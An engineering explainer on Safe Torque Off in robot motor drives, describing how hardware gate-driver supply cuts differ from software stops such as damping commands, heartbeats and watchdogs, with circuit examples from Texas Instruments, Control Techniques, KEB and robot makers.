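# Safe Torque Off on AI-Controlled Robots: How Cutting Motor Power in Hardware Differs from Stopping in Software

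## What is Safe Torque Off, and how does power reach a robot's motors?

Safe Torque Off (STO) is a safety function of electric motor drives, the electronic units that control a motor's speed and force by feeding it current. While STO is active, the drive cannot make its motor produce torque (turning force), whatever commands it receives. Machine builders use STO on conveyors, machine tools and robot arms, most often to keep a machine still while someone reaches into it. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide for machine designers, quotes the definition from IEC 61800-5-2, the international standard for safety functions in drives: "This function prevents force-producing power from being provided to the motor."

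Neural networks now generate the movements of many robots, and nobody can check every possible command in advance. Safe Torque Off (STO) acts close to the motor, in a circuit that contains no part of the network and works the same way whatever commands the network issues.

### From the policy to the motor

On an AI-controlled humanoid robot, the command to straighten a knee begins in a learned policy, a neural network that converts sensor readings into target positions for the joints. *SENTINEL* (2025) describes a system that turns language instructions into whole-body movement on the Unitree G1 humanoid. Its policy sets targets for 29 joints 50 times a second. Some robots stack several networks. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid maker Figure, describes a slow network that sets goals, another that produces joint targets 200 times a second, and a third that sends commands to the joints'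 actuators 1,000 times a second.

A target position moves nothing by itself. The next stage, the motion controller, compares the target with the joint's measured position and works out a torque that will close the gap. The usual rule is short:

torque = P × (target angle − measured angle) + D × (target speed − measured speed)

P and D are fixed gains. If P were 100 newton-metres per radian (an illustrative value), a knee at rest 0.1 radian short of its target would get 10 newton-metres of torque. The D term damps the motion because the target speed for a joint like this is normally zero.

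This loop often runs much faster than the policy. On the bicycle robot in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), the policy runs at 50 Hz and the joint controllers at 8 kHz, so the controllers run 160 cycles for each target from the policy. The loop may also run on separate hardware. In *Booster Gym* (2025), a training framework for walking humanoids, it runs on a controller built into the motor unit.

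Torque in a motor comes from current. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) notes that when learned policies run on real robots, low-level controllers therefore convert torque into current commands. The drive processor, a small computer in the drive, calculates a pattern of on and off pulses that will push the right current through the motor. These pulses are too weak to operate the drive's six large power transistors directly, so each transistor has a gate driver that amplifies them. Together, the six transistors form the inverter, which turns direct current from a battery or a rectifier into the three-phase current that the motor needs.

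*Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of a complete small humanoid, which illustrate the path to the motors. The policy runs on a $129 mini PC in the torso. Four data buses link that PC to 22 joint actuators and carry messages 250 times a second. Each actuator contains a motor sold for drones and its own $19 driver board. One battery powers the robot.

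### Why the motor needs all that switching

A toy motor with brushes spins when connected to a battery because sliding contacts on the shaft keep redirecting the current as it turns. A brushless motor, the type in Chi and colleagues' robot, has no such contacts, so connecting a battery to two of its three wires makes the shaft twitch once and stop.

A brushless motor of this kind has permanent magnets on its rotor and three sets of fixed windings around them. Current in the windings creates a magnetic field, and the rotor turns until its magnets line up with the field. At that point the torque falls to zero. To keep the rotor turning, the field has to keep moving ahead of the magnets.

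The inverter moves the motor's magnetic field. It has six transistors arranged in three pairs, one pair for each of the motor's wires, A, B and C. The upper transistor in each pair connects its wire to the positive side of the supply, and the lower one connects it to the negative side. In the simplest scheme, current flows from A to B, then A to C, B to C, B to A, C to A and C to B, and the sequence repeats. Each step turns the field by a sixth of its cycle. Practical drives blend these steps smoothly by switching the transistors thousands of times a second, in time with the rotor. If the sequence freezes at any step, the rotor lines up with the field and stops. If all six transistors stay off, the supply cannot drive current through the motor.

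So torque requires the inverter to keep switching correctly, and a broken inverter cannot do that. Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017), an introduction from a motor manufacturer, describes the worst case, in which two transistors in different pairs conduct when they should not. A large current flows until a fuse blows or the inverter destroys itself. A permanent-magnet motor may jerk by part of a turn, but it cannot run. Werner and colleagues, who work at the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, also rule out electrical interference or failed parts in the power stage producing a working pulse pattern by chance. They do not rule out a fault at the drive's inputs or in its control electronics that starts correct pulses at the wrong moment. STO exists for that case, and a bad command from a learned policy has the same effect at the inverter, where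 correctly formed pulses produce unwanted motion.

### Where a software stop acts, and where STO acts

Texas Instruments' *Implementing STO functionality with diagnostic and monitoring for industrial motor drives* (2019) marks several points at which a designer can take torque away from a motor. The control system can set the requested torque to zero or disable the pulses. Hardware can shut off the gate drivers or their power supplies. A switch can disconnect the whole inverter from the mains. Placed on the path from policy to motor, the options look like this:

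| Stage | What it passes on | Stop that can act here |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Target joint positions | Software stop: output a resting pose, or no new targets |
| Motion controller | Torque or current command | Software stop: hold position, or request zero torque |
| Drive processor | Six streams of on/off pulses | Software stop: cease generating pulses |
| Gate drivers | Amplified pulses, one stream per transistor | STO: block the pulses or cut the drivers' supply |
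| Inverter | Three-phase current | Switch in the supply or in the motor cable |
| Motor | Torque at the joint | Mechanical brake |

The stops in the first three rows work only if an ordinary program is running, receives the stop command and carries it out. A stop that depends on a program in this way is a software stop, even when the program runs inside the drive. STO takes effect after the last of those programs, so even if the drive processor keeps producing flawless pulses, none of them reach the transistors. *Safe Torque Off*, an application guide from the drive maker Control Techniques, explains that the cut is made there because a drive's processor and software are so complex that a designer can hardly prove the disable function would still work after every possible failure.

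### Three ways to stop

STO lets the motor coast, which does not suit every machine. IEC 60204-1, the general standard for machines' electrical equipment, divides stops into categories by what happens to the power.

A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. For example, when a worker opens the door of a robot cell, the arm's motors lose power mid-swing, and friction or the joint brakes bring the arm to rest. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake first and then lose power, as when a warehouse robot carrying a tall stack of boxes slows to a standstill before its drives switch off. A category 2 stop also begins with controlled braking, but the power stays on. An arm holding a car door in place while a worker fits the bolts has to stop this way, or the door would sag.

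STO on its own gives a category 0 stop. Safe Stop 1 (SS1), the drive function for a category 1 stop, brakes the motor and then applies STO. On a machine already at rest, STO guards against an unexpected start.

Legged robots are hard to fit into these stop categories. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell at Siemens in which a stop demand makes a walking humanoid stand still and balance under power. The paper "tentatively" likens this to category 1 but leaves the classification open until someone verifies whether and when the robot finally loses power. Keeping the power on to hold the stop is closer to the wording of category 2.

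### From a sensor or a button to the drive

In a safety function, a sensor or button requests the stop, a safety controller evaluates the signal, and the drive acts on it. The safety controller is a relay unit or programmable controller with a safety rating, meaning that its maker designed it to a functional safety standard and an assessment put a limit on its dangerous failures. In Ding and colleagues' cell, a light curtain (a row of light beams across the one open side) and an emergency stop button both feed the same safety controller. On a conventional robot, that controller would switch the drives' STO inputs.

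The light curtain and the button trigger two different kinds of stop. A protective stop comes automatically from a safeguard. When a hand breaks a beam of the light curtain, the robot stops whether or not anyone has noticed the danger. An emergency stop comes from a person who sees something go wrong and presses the button. Ding and colleagues treat the light curtain as the main protection and the button as a supplement, which is the usual ranking in machine safety. Werner and colleagues write that an emergency stop adds to good design and automatic safeguards and must never replace them. It must work in every operating mode and be category 0 or 1, and releasing the button must not restart the machine.

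Many safety chains have two channels, which are independent paths that can each carry out the safety function, so either one alone can stop the motor. Nidec says the channels usually need to check each other. Without that check, a machine could run for years with one failed channel, and a fault in the other would then remove the protection altogether.

Engineers rate such a chain by its dangerous failures, the faults that leave it unable to act when needed. Faults that stop the robot unnecessarily do not count. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Two scales grade the chain on this frequency and on requirements for its structure and design. Performance Level (PL), from ISO 13849-1, runs from a to e, with e the most demanding. Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from IEC 62061, runs from 1 to 3 for machinery. PL e and SIL 3 correspond roughly, though Control Techniques warn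 against treating the scales as exact equivalents. They also stress that the grade applies to the complete chain, so a drive with an excellent STO circuit cannot make up for a poor door switch.

STO is a result that a designer can in principle achieve in several ways, including through the drive's ordinary enable input, but the grade depends heavily on where the stop acts. Werner and colleagues rate a stop that passes only through the drive's own microprocessor no higher than PL b, and most machine applications require a higher level.

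### What people mistake for STO

STO is most often confused with the red emergency stop button. The button is at the start of the chain and STO is at the end, and either can be used without the other. For example, a door switch can trigger STO, and an emergency stop can open a switch in the mains supply instead. Control Techniques note that some applications require purely electromechanical disconnection for the emergency stop, and STO does not meet that requirement. Even specialists mix up the terms. Texas Instruments write that opening a guard door triggers an "emergency stop" through STO, although by the usual definitions a door switch causes a protective stop.

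STO also does not make a robot safe to repair. It stops the transistors from switching but does not disconnect any wires, so dangerous voltage can remain at the motor terminals. Anyone who opens the drive or handles its cables needs an isolating switch, and must be able to lock it open if someone else could turn it back on without being seen.

Shutting down the AI's computer is also different from STO. Many robots have motor controllers with their own processors, and when the targets stop coming, a controller may hold the last one, let the joint go limp or follow some other fallback, depending on its programming. With STO, the computer stays on, the cameras keep recording and the policy keeps sending targets, but the motors produce no torque.

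### From contactors to a circuit in the drive

Before drives had STO built in, designers relied on contactors, heavy electromagnetic switches in the motor's supply. Contacts can weld shut, so where a failure might injure someone, designers typically put two contactors in series and monitored both. This arrangement is awkward between a drive and its motor. An alternating-current contactor needs the current to pass through zero many times a second to put out the arc that forms as the contacts part, but a drive's output at low speed is close to direct current. Control Techniques warn that the arc can then start a fire or weld both contactors at once. Contactors on the mains side of the drive avoid this arc, but Werner and colleagues point out that the motor cannot move again until the drive's internal capacitors have recharged, and that the inrush of current wears the contacts.

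Drive makers moved the power cutoff inside the drive. Some older designs used a relay to cut power to the components that pass pulses to the gate drivers, and later ones do the same with solid-state circuits. The German institute's first guide to safety with such drives dates from 2003 and had to be rewritten after IEC 61800-5-2 standardized the definitions of the built-in safety functions. STO is now also used in passenger lifts, where European rules traditionally called for two contactors in the motor circuit. Control Techniques' drives can replace one contactor directly, or both if two monitored relays in series control the STO input.

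## How does a Safe Torque Off circuit remove torque?

A power transistor in the inverter conducts only while its gate driver holds a voltage on its control terminal. STO circuits therefore interrupt either the weak pulses on their way to the transistors or the small supplies that power the gate drivers, rather than disconnecting the heavy motor cables. They do this at the hardware gate, the circuit through which the pulses or the supply must pass.

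The supplies carry very little power compared with the power they control. Texas Instruments' *TUEV-Assessed Safe Torque Off (STO) Reference Design for Industrial Drives (IEC 61800-5-2)* is a circuit that drive makers can copy into their own products. On its test board, the switch for one of the supplies carried about 90 milliamps at 24 volts, or roughly 2 watts, while an industrial inverter can deliver thousands of watts.

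A gate driver of this type has an input side and an output side with insulation between them. The input side receives pulses from the drive processor and works at the processor's low voltage. The output side connects to the power transistors, which may be at several hundred volts. Each side needs its own supply, and the driver can turn its transistor on only when both supplies are present.

### Two inputs and two supplies

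Texas Instruments' circuit has two inputs, STO_1 and STO_2, and the motor can run only while both carry 24 volts. When the safety controller removes the voltage from STO_1, the stop proceeds as follows:

1. An isolated receiver converts the missing 24 volts into a low signal at 3.3-volt logic level.
2. A filter made of a resistor and a capacitor delays the change slightly, so that very short dips have no effect.
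3. The output of an AND gate, a logic chip that gives a high signal only when both its inputs are high, goes low.
4. This opens a load switch, a small transistor switch in a supply line, and the input sides of all six gate drivers lose their 3.3 volts.
5. Once that supply has fallen below about 2.25 volts, each gate driver switches its output off, even if pulses are still arriving.
6. The six power transistors stop conducting, and the current in the motor dies away.

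STO_2 has its own receiver, filter, AND gate and load switch, but it cuts a different supply. Its load switch feeds 24 volts to a converter that makes the +15 and −8 volts for the output sides of the gate drivers. When the converter loses its input, those voltages decay and resistors pull the control terminals of the power transistors down to zero.

Either input can stop the motor on its own, provided that no single failed part can block both. Texas Instruments changed the board to meet this condition. An earlier version used one chip to receive both inputs and another to hold the logic for both channels. The revised version uses separate chips for each channel.

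If a robot's policy keeps running during a stop, the drive processor may go on sending correct 3.3-volt pulses to gate drivers that have just lost their 3.3-volt supply. Texas Instruments' *Overview STO Concept TIDA-01599* explains that current from those pulses can flow backwards through a gate driver's input and into its supply line, which could partly power the chip that STO is meant to switch off. Two transistors prevent this by tying the supply line to ground whenever STO_1 is active, and either of them is enough.

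### The monitoring microcontroller and the TÜV SÜD assessment

The second input of the AND gate in each channel comes from a monitoring microcontroller. The load switch stays closed only while the STO input and the microcontroller both enable it. The microcontroller can therefore trigger a stop itself but cannot cancel one triggered by the safety controller.

The microcontroller's main task is to test the load switches. At least ten times a second, it turns each switch off for 200 microseconds and checks that the voltage behind it responds. Capacitors power the gate drivers during this gap, so the motor keeps running. If a switch fails to open, the microcontroller sends an off signal to both channels, and the working channel stops the motor.

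TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, assessed the hardware architecture and found it "generally suitable" for SIL 3 and PL e. The assessment did not cover the microcontroller or its software. Texas Instruments leaves the user to assess the circuit board layout, the protection against wrong supply voltages, and any common cause that could disable both channels at once. It also leaves the user to calculate whether the circuit meets its target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The concept assumes that every fault in the converter brings its output to zero.

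These exclusions weaken the rating because the architecture requires automatic tests that detect at least 90% of dangerous failures, and the unassessed microcontroller runs those tests. If the tests do not work, one load switch could stick closed and go unnoticed for years until the other sticks too. Texas Instruments writes that only two simultaneous faults can defeat the safety function, and the robot would then have both, even though they began years apart. A company that copied the board but wrote poor monitoring software could therefore have only one working channel in its robot, even though the circuit diagram shows two.

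### A supply that only the enable input can provide

Control Techniques takes a different approach, which improves on the "hardware enable" terminal found in many ordinary drives. When that terminal is off, a logic chip between the processor and the gate drivers blocks the pulses. This is better than relying on the processor to stop them, because the chip runs no program that could crash or behave unexpectedly.

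A logic chip is a weak safeguard because it is as likely to fail on as off. It always has power, so an internal short circuit can leave it passing pulses even when the enable terminal is off. The motor still runs normally with this fault, so nobody notices it until someone switches the terminal off and the motor keeps turning.

In Control Techniques' STO circuit, the pulses reach the power stage through six optocouplers, one for each transistor. An optocoupler uses a light-emitting diode (LED) and a light sensor to carry a signal across insulation. A fail-safe circuit powers the LEDs using only energy from the 24 volts at the enable input. Without those 24 volts, the LEDs stay dark and the transistors stay off, even if the processor keeps producing pulses.

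A broken part can easily interrupt a supply like this, but lighting the LEDs with the input off would take a combination of faults that brought in power from elsewhere in the drive. Control Techniques writes that any single component fault inside the drive either has no noticeable effect or disables the drive. This is the manufacturer's own claim, although an independent approval body has verified the failure data behind it.

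*What is Safe Torque Off (STO)?* (Bullick, 2019) describes one way to build such a supply, which the drive maker KEB uses. A transformer carries power from the STO input to the optocouplers. Transformers pass only changing voltages, so the drive has to keep switching the 24 volts on and off to send power across. If a part in that switching circuit sticks on or off, the transformer passes no power and the motor loses torque.

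KEB's drives also divide the inverter between the two inputs. STO1 supplies the optocouplers for the three upper transistors, and STO2 supplies those for the three lower ones. Losing either half is enough to remove torque, because current from the supply has to enter the motor through an upper transistor and leave through a lower one.

The Texas Instruments circuit uses a logic chip in each channel. Control Techniques consider this kind of part too weak to rely on alone, but the circuit compensates with a second channel and constant testing. Control Techniques' basic version has one channel and no self-test, because a stuck part inside it leads to a stop anyway. Its weak point is the wiring outside the drive, where a fault could put 24 volts on the enable input. Control Techniques recommend protected wiring or a second way to cut the power, and they also sell drives with two STO inputs.

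Other drives leave the supplies on and block the pulses. In SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept*, a two-channel circuit stops the pulses before they reach the power transistors. If the drive detects that the two channels disagree, it locks the pulses off. To release them, someone must switch the drive's 24-volt supply or its STO signal off and on again.

### Cutting the power somewhere else

A designer could also remove torque by opening a switch in the power path. On a mains-powered machine, the switch is a contactor, either before the drive or between the drive and the motor. On a battery-powered robot, the equivalent of the contactor before the drive is a switch between the battery and the DC bus, the pair of conductors that feeds all the joint drives.

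Removing torque by opening a contactor in the motor cable depends on the drive, although it seems the most direct method. Control Techniques insists that the motor current must fall to zero before the contactor opens, because of arcing at low motor speeds. The control system therefore has to disable the drive and wait for the current to decay before opening the contacts. By then the drive has already removed the torque, and the contactor adds only a physical gap in the cable.

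A battery switch disconnects every joint from the battery at once. However, battery current is direct current and never passes through zero, so a contactor needs a special design to put out the arc that forms when its contacts open. Transistor switches avoid the arc, but both types of switch leave energy in the capacitors of the joint drives.

The stored energy is easy to calculate. Suppose that the capacitors on a 48-volt bus add up to 10 millifarads (0.01 farads):

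energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage² = ½ × 0.01 × 48² ≈ 11.5 joules

That is enough to lift a 1 kg object by about 1.2 metres or, without losses, to turn a joint through 66 degrees with 10 newton-metres of torque.

How long the robot can still move under power depends on how much power it draws. A 48-volt drive may keep working until the bus falls to about 24 volts, and by then it has used three quarters of the stored energy, or 8.6 joules. Joints that together draw 400 watts would use that much in about 22 milliseconds. A robot standing still and drawing 50 watts would take about 170 milliseconds, during which its policy could still command a movement. Joints that are slowing down can also act as generators and return energy to the bus.

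STO leaves the same 11.5 joules in the capacitors, but the drive cannot turn that energy into torque while its transistors are off. Mains-powered drives store much more energy. On a 400-volt supply, the bus runs at about 560 volts, and a 1-millifarad capacitor at that voltage stores around 157 joules.

| Cut-off point | Speed | Wear | Arcing | Energy left in the capacitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
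| Contactor in the mains supply | Torque can continue until the capacitors run down | Moving contacts, with an inrush of current at each restart | Limited, because mains current passes through zero | The drive can still use it |
| Contactor in the motor cable | The drive must stop the current first | Moving contacts, which arcs can burn or weld | Severe at low motor speed if current is flowing | It cannot reach the motor |
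| Switch between battery and DC bus | Torque can continue until the capacitors run down | Moving contacts if it is a contactor, and inrush at restart | Hard to put out in a contactor, none in a transistor switch | The drives can still use it |
| Gate-driver supply (STO) | A few milliseconds to about 20 | No moving parts | None | It cannot produce torque |

Contactors themselves also switch more slowly. Texas Instruments describes electronic switching as significantly quicker than electromechanical switching, but gives no opening times.

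### Why some drives take 20 milliseconds

Control Techniques gives 20 milliseconds as an example of its drives' maximum STO response time. Yaskawa, another drive maker, calls its version Safe Disable and allows at most 3 milliseconds. A joint turning at 5 radians per second would move about 6 degrees before torque stops if the response took 20 milliseconds, and less than 1 degree if it took 3. A policy running at 50 Hz sends one more target in 20 milliseconds.

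Control Techniques explain that the response is slow because the input has to tolerate test pulses. Many safety controllers briefly switch their own outputs off to check that they still can, and each test would stop the motor if the drive responded without a delay. These drives must therefore ignore interruptions of up to 1 millisecond.

The filter in Texas Instruments' circuit shows how an input can distinguish a test from a stop. A 3.3-microfarad capacitor holds the signal voltage up and discharges through 1,000 ohms of resistance when the signal goes low. Multiplying the two values gives a time constant of 3.3 milliseconds, the time in which the voltage falls to 37% of its starting value:

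voltage after time t = 3.3 V × e^(−t / 3.3 ms)

After 1 millisecond the voltage is still about 2.4 volts by this formula (Texas Instruments gives 2.8 volts), and the logic chip treats it as high. If the test pulse ends there, the capacitor recharges and the motor never loses torque. During a real stop the voltage keeps falling, to about 1.2 volts after 3.3 milliseconds, and the load switch opens on the way down. In Texas Instruments' tests, 1-millisecond pulses did not trigger a stop, as intended. Texas Instruments specifies that a valid stop signal lasts longer than 2 milliseconds and assumes that the input never receives pulses between 1 and 2 milliseconds long.

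Control Techniques also uses a resistor and a capacitor at the input to keep out high-frequency noise. With typical values of 3,300 ohms and 22 nanofarads, their time constant is less than a tenth of a millisecond, so they cannot account for the 20 milliseconds.

After the filter, the gate-driver supply takes time to run down. On an earlier version of the Texas Instruments board, the gate driver signalled a lost supply 2.7 milliseconds after STO_1 went low and 7.4 milliseconds after STO_2 did. Larger capacitors behind the load switches keep the gate drivers steadier during the microcontroller's tests but lengthen these times, which makes a real stop slower.

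Those measurements are not a guarantee. Texas Instruments specifies a nominal response time of 10 milliseconds and a maximum of 200. Anyone calculating how far a robot arm could travel after a stop request would have to use the maximum unless tests and analysis of the finished drive support a lower figure.

Texas Instruments suggests also sending the STO signal to the drive's microcontroller, so that it stops generating pulses. On the same early board, this ended the pulses within 1.52 milliseconds, faster than cutting either supply. A robot can benefit from that speed, but the safety case has to rely on the supply cuts, because they still work if the microcontroller fails.

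Yaskawa require the STO inputs to stay off for at least 3 milliseconds, because the drive may not enter STO if they come back on sooner. A safety controller therefore has to hold its stop signal long enough for the drive to act on it.

### One stop signal for many joints

A robot arm has a drive for each joint, and all of them usually have to lose torque together. The simplest wiring connects their STO inputs in parallel to one output of the safety controller, so that switching this output from 24 volts to zero signals every drive at once. The drive manufacturer Control Techniques allows this but recommends no more than 12 inputs on a line for SIL 3, because each drive adds a small chance of a dangerous failure.

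The safety controller must also handle the drives' electrical load. Based on Control Techniques' typical values, the inputs of 12 drives draw about 87 milliamps at 24 volts and have 264 nanofarads of capacitance. That capacitance slows the fall in voltage when the controller tests its output. If the voltage falls too slowly, the controller may report a fault in a healthy line.

A six-joint industrial arm fits easily within the limit of 12, but the Unitree G1 humanoid in the *SENTINEL* research has 29 joints under policy control. According to Texas Instruments (2025), a humanoid's wrist and hand typically have eight or more motors per side. A robot with 29 body joints and eight further motors at the end of each arm would have 45 drives and need four lines, because three lines of 12 inputs cover only 36 drives.

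If a legged robot's arms and legs have separate STO lines, the safety controller can remove torque from the arms while the legs keep the robot standing. Separate lines require more wiring, however. Two-channel STO doubles the number of signal lines, and the wires have to pass through hips, knees and shoulders that bend thousands of times a day.

### STO in 48-volt joint drives

Most of the circuits above come from drives for mains-powered machinery, but a robot's drive often has to fit inside the joint. In *Design Smaller Safe Torque Off (STO) Systems*, Yamanaka notes that collaborative robots, mobile robots and similar machines typically run on 48 to 60 volts and leave little room for electronics.

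Limited space makes STO harder to analyse. A conventional design has six separate gate drivers, each simple enough for an engineer to work out how it can fail. A smaller design puts all six in one chip, so the engineer needs the chip maker's help to know how it can fail. Yamanaka, writing for Texas Instruments, presents a family of such chips with documentation to support this analysis. TÜV SÜD evaluated an STO concept built around one of these chips against the requirements of SIL 3 and PL e.

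Texas Instruments' *48V, 85A Small Form-Factor Three-Phase Inverter Reference Design for Integrated Motor Drives* is meant for larger robot motors, from 1.5 to 4 kilowatts. The board measures 80 by 98 millimetres, so it can fit inside the motor's housing. Its gate-driver chips have separate supply pins for the upper and lower transistors, and the board uses this to provide three ways to stop the motor:

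- One load switch cuts the supply for driving the upper transistors of all three phases.
- Another load switch cuts the supply for driving the lower transistors.
- A third path disables the buffer chips that pass the processor's pulses to the gate drivers, or cuts their power.

The first two paths divide the inverter the way KEB's STO inputs do. Either an external signal or the drive's own microcontroller can trigger the third path, which is a software stop when the microcontroller triggers it. Texas Instruments describes the shutdown options as "not fully tested yet", so the board shows how a joint drive could implement STO but does not provide a proven safety function. The design is also a chip maker's proposal, and a robot maker who adopts the inverter can leave the shutdown paths unused.

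Texas Instruments (2025) describes a typical layout for the small motors in a robot hand, in which one chip contains the power transistors, gate drivers and current sensing for all three phases. The connections between the gate drivers and the transistors are sealed inside the package, so a designer has access only to the pins. If the chip has no separate supply pin for its gate drivers, the designer can only block the pulses at its inputs or cut power to the whole hand. Cutting power has the same problem as the battery switch, because the fingers can keep gripping until the capacitors in the hand run down.

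## How do software stops work, and how do they fail?

The program behind a software stop may brake the motors, let the joints go limp or operate a physical power switch, so two stop buttons on the same robot can have different effects.

### Stop messages and damping commands

An operator can send a stop message to the learned policy or the program around it, which should then end the movement and bring the robot into a resting pose. This works only if the policy still behaves sensibly, and operators often want to stop a robot because its policy no longer does.

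A stop command sent to the motion controller bypasses the policy. It usually sets the robot's target speed to zero, and a legged robot then stands still, using its motors to balance. The University of Southampton's guide to the Unitree Go2, a robot dog, lists two stop commands. "stop_move" ends the current motion, while "damp" has high priority and can serve as an emergency stop.

Southampton describes damping as locking the joints. The University of Melbourne also uses the word "lock" in its instructions for a robot dog, but adds that the dog drops to the ground, which it would not do if its joints locked. Unitree defines damping mode on its G1 humanoid more carefully, as a state in which the motors stop active motion and anyone who swings a limb feels clear resistance. In the G1's zero-torque mode, the limbs swing without that resistance.

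A controller can produce damping with the torque formula for a joint by setting both P and the target speed to zero:

torque = −D × measured speed

If D is 10 newton-metre-seconds per radian, a joint turning at 2 radians per second meets 20 newton-metres of resistance, but a joint at rest meets none. If the robot's weight loads a bent knee with a steady 20 newton-metres, the knee starts to fold and speeds up until it reaches 2 radians per second, where the damping cancels the load. At that speed it folds through 90 degrees in about 0.8 seconds. This damping also needs a working speed measurement, drive processor and inverter, so STO would remove it.

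### Ending the control process

Someone testing a new policy may stop it by ending the program that runs it, for instance with a keyboard shortcut on a laptop. The operating system can do this even if the program no longer responds. However, the motors receive no stop command, so their next movement depends on what their controllers do when commands stop arriving. If a controller holds a target speed of 1 metre per second, a wheeled robot keeps driving.

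Commands that expire make a robot stop even if the program controlling it crashes. In *Robot Services*, part of the programming guide for its four-legged robot Spot, Boston Dynamics encourages developers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them for this reason. If each command lasts half a second, a robot walking at 1 metre per second travels at most half a metre after the program crashes, plus its braking distance.

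### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals. A watchdog is a timer on the receiving side that triggers a stop when the messages cease. The robot therefore stops if the link breaks or the sender crashes, just as it would on a stop command.

Spot's software emergency stop uses a heartbeat. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, it works as follows:

1. A program sends Spot a configuration that lists the endpoints, which are the programs that must stay in contact with the robot, and sets a timeout for each.
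2. Each endpoint registers with the robot.
3. Each endpoint checks in repeatedly and states a stop level. NONE allows the motors to have power, CUT removes their power immediately, and SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes Spot try to stop and sit down before it removes the power.
4. Spot answers each check-in with a new number. The endpoint must invert every binary digit of that number in its next check-in, so 1010 becomes 0101.
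5. A wrong answer does not reset the timeout. If an endpoint's timeout runs out, Spot turns off motor power.

DroneDeploy, whose software can act as an endpoint for Spot, says that Boston Dynamics' own tablet is the only endpoint when an operator drives the robot with it.

The changing number shows that a live program is answering, because a faulty network device that repeated an old message would give the wrong answer. It does not show that the robot is behaving well, since a laptop can keep answering correctly while Spot walks towards a staircase with nobody watching.

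How far a robot travels after losing contact depends largely on the timeout. Spot's firmware, the low-level software built into its electronics, verifies messages from one particular endpoint, and Boston Dynamics allows that endpoint a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. With that setting, Spot could lose contact and keep walking until its battery ran out. With a timeout of 2 seconds and a speed of 1 metre per second, it would cover about 2 metres. A much shorter timeout would stop the robot at every brief gap in the wireless link.

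Since version 3.3 of Spot's software, developers can run the robot without this service. Spot can also have hardware emergency stops, and any active stop, in hardware or software, prevents the motors from powering on.

### Buttons on robots, remotes and screens

A button's appearance is a poor guide to the kind of stop it triggers. The RBQ, a four-legged robot from the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics, has a red push button on its rear and an Emergency button at the top of its app. According to the company's *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the app button cuts power to all motors, while the physical button puts all joints into High Damping, in which they resist outside forces but accept no torque or position commands.

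Not all of Rainbow Robotics' robots follow this pattern. On the RB-Y1, both the push button and the remote emergency stop cut the power, as the company's *E‑Stop Basics* explains.

Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* describes a sample program with an on-screen red STOP button that cuts power to Spot's motors. Like the RBQ's on-screen button, it starts a software stop that ends in a power cut. The click has to pass through a computer, a program and a network link before the power is cut. If the computer freezes, the button does nothing, but the program also stops checking in with Spot, and the motors lose power when the timeout expires.

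Pressing L2 and B together on the remote control triggers the emergency stop on Unitree's G1, which puts the robot into damping mode. For Unitree's large four-legged B2, the *B2 User Manual* from the distributor MYBOTSHOP gives L1 and A instead. MYBOTSHOP's *R1 User Manual* gives L2 and B for the R1 humanoid, but held for more than five seconds. On the older Go1 robot dog, Weston Robot's *Go1 Robot Dog* instructs users to hold an OFF button for one second, which cuts motor power and drops the robot. Someone who learned on a G1 could easily press the wrong buttons on a B2, and an R1 moving towards someone could reach them before the operator has held the buttons long enough.

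The table lists what has to keep working for each type of stop:

| Stop | What must still work | What the motors do |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the policy | Sender and its power supply, link, robot's computer and operating system, receiving program, policy, motion controller, joint sensors, drives | Move the robot into a resting pose |
| Zero-speed command | Sender and its power supply, link, receiving program and its computer, motion controller, joint and balance sensors, drives | Brake, then hold or balance under power |
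| Damping command | Sender and its power supply, link, receiving program and its computer, speed measurement, drives | Resist movement, but sink under load |
| Ending the control process | Access to the computer, operating system, the fallback in the controllers below, any sensors it uses, drives | Hold, brake or go limp, depending on the fallback |
| Loss of a heartbeat | Watchdog, its processor and clock, the program or circuit it triggers, and the drives if the robot brakes first | Lose power, or brake or sit first |
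| Button in an app or on a remote | Button or touchscreen, device battery, app or device software, radio link, receiving program, and everything that the requested stop needs | Whatever the maker assigned to the button |

A heartbeat has the shortest list because its sender and link can fail without preventing the stop.

### Frozen programs, late stops and wrong modes

A program can freeze when it gets stuck in a loop or waits for a camera image that never arrives. While frozen, it doesn't read stop messages.

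An overloaded processor can delay a software stop, which is harder to notice than a stop that fails completely. AgiBot gives 1.5 metres per second as the top speed of its X2 humanoid. At that speed, a robot would travel another 75 centimetres if a burst of image processing delayed the stop by half a second. A test on an idle robot might not reveal the delay, because the processor has little else to do.

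If the network fails, a stop message cannot arrive, and the robot will stop only if it is designed to do so when a regular heartbeat signal goes missing or its last command expires. The sending device can fail too. AgiBot puts the X2's emergency stop on the remote control and warns that a low battery in the remote may prevent the robot from changing modes.

A watchdog should catch faults like these, but one that runs on the same computer can fail too. If the operating system crashes, the watchdog's timer stops with it. The watchdog can also miss a fault on a working computer if the developer sends the heartbeat from a separate part of the program, because the heartbeat continues when the part that controls movement gets stuck.

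Some robots therefore have a watchdog outside the main computer. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes a separate unit on the wheeled robot Panther. If the computer's heartbeat stops, this unit immediately stops the motor drivers and, in the normal setting, keeps the emergency stop active afterwards. The stop buttons on the robot's web page and gamepad send the computer a request to stop its heartbeat, so pressing one has the same effect as a crash of the program that sends the heartbeat. On Rethink Robotics' robots, the motor controller triggers an emergency stop when the main computer's heartbeat stops. None of these watchdogs reacts if the computer keeps sending regular heartbeats along with dangerous commands.

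The next command can also overwrite a stop that has already taken effect. If a policy issues new targets 50 times a second and another program sends a single zero-speed command, the stop may last no more than 20 milliseconds.

Unitree documents a related conflict on the G1, where a built-in program starts with the robot and regularly sends zero-speed commands, even when nobody touches the remote control. If a developer's program sends its own commands at the same time, the two sets can conflict and make the robot jitter. Repeated zero-speed commands therefore don't guarantee that the robot will stand still.

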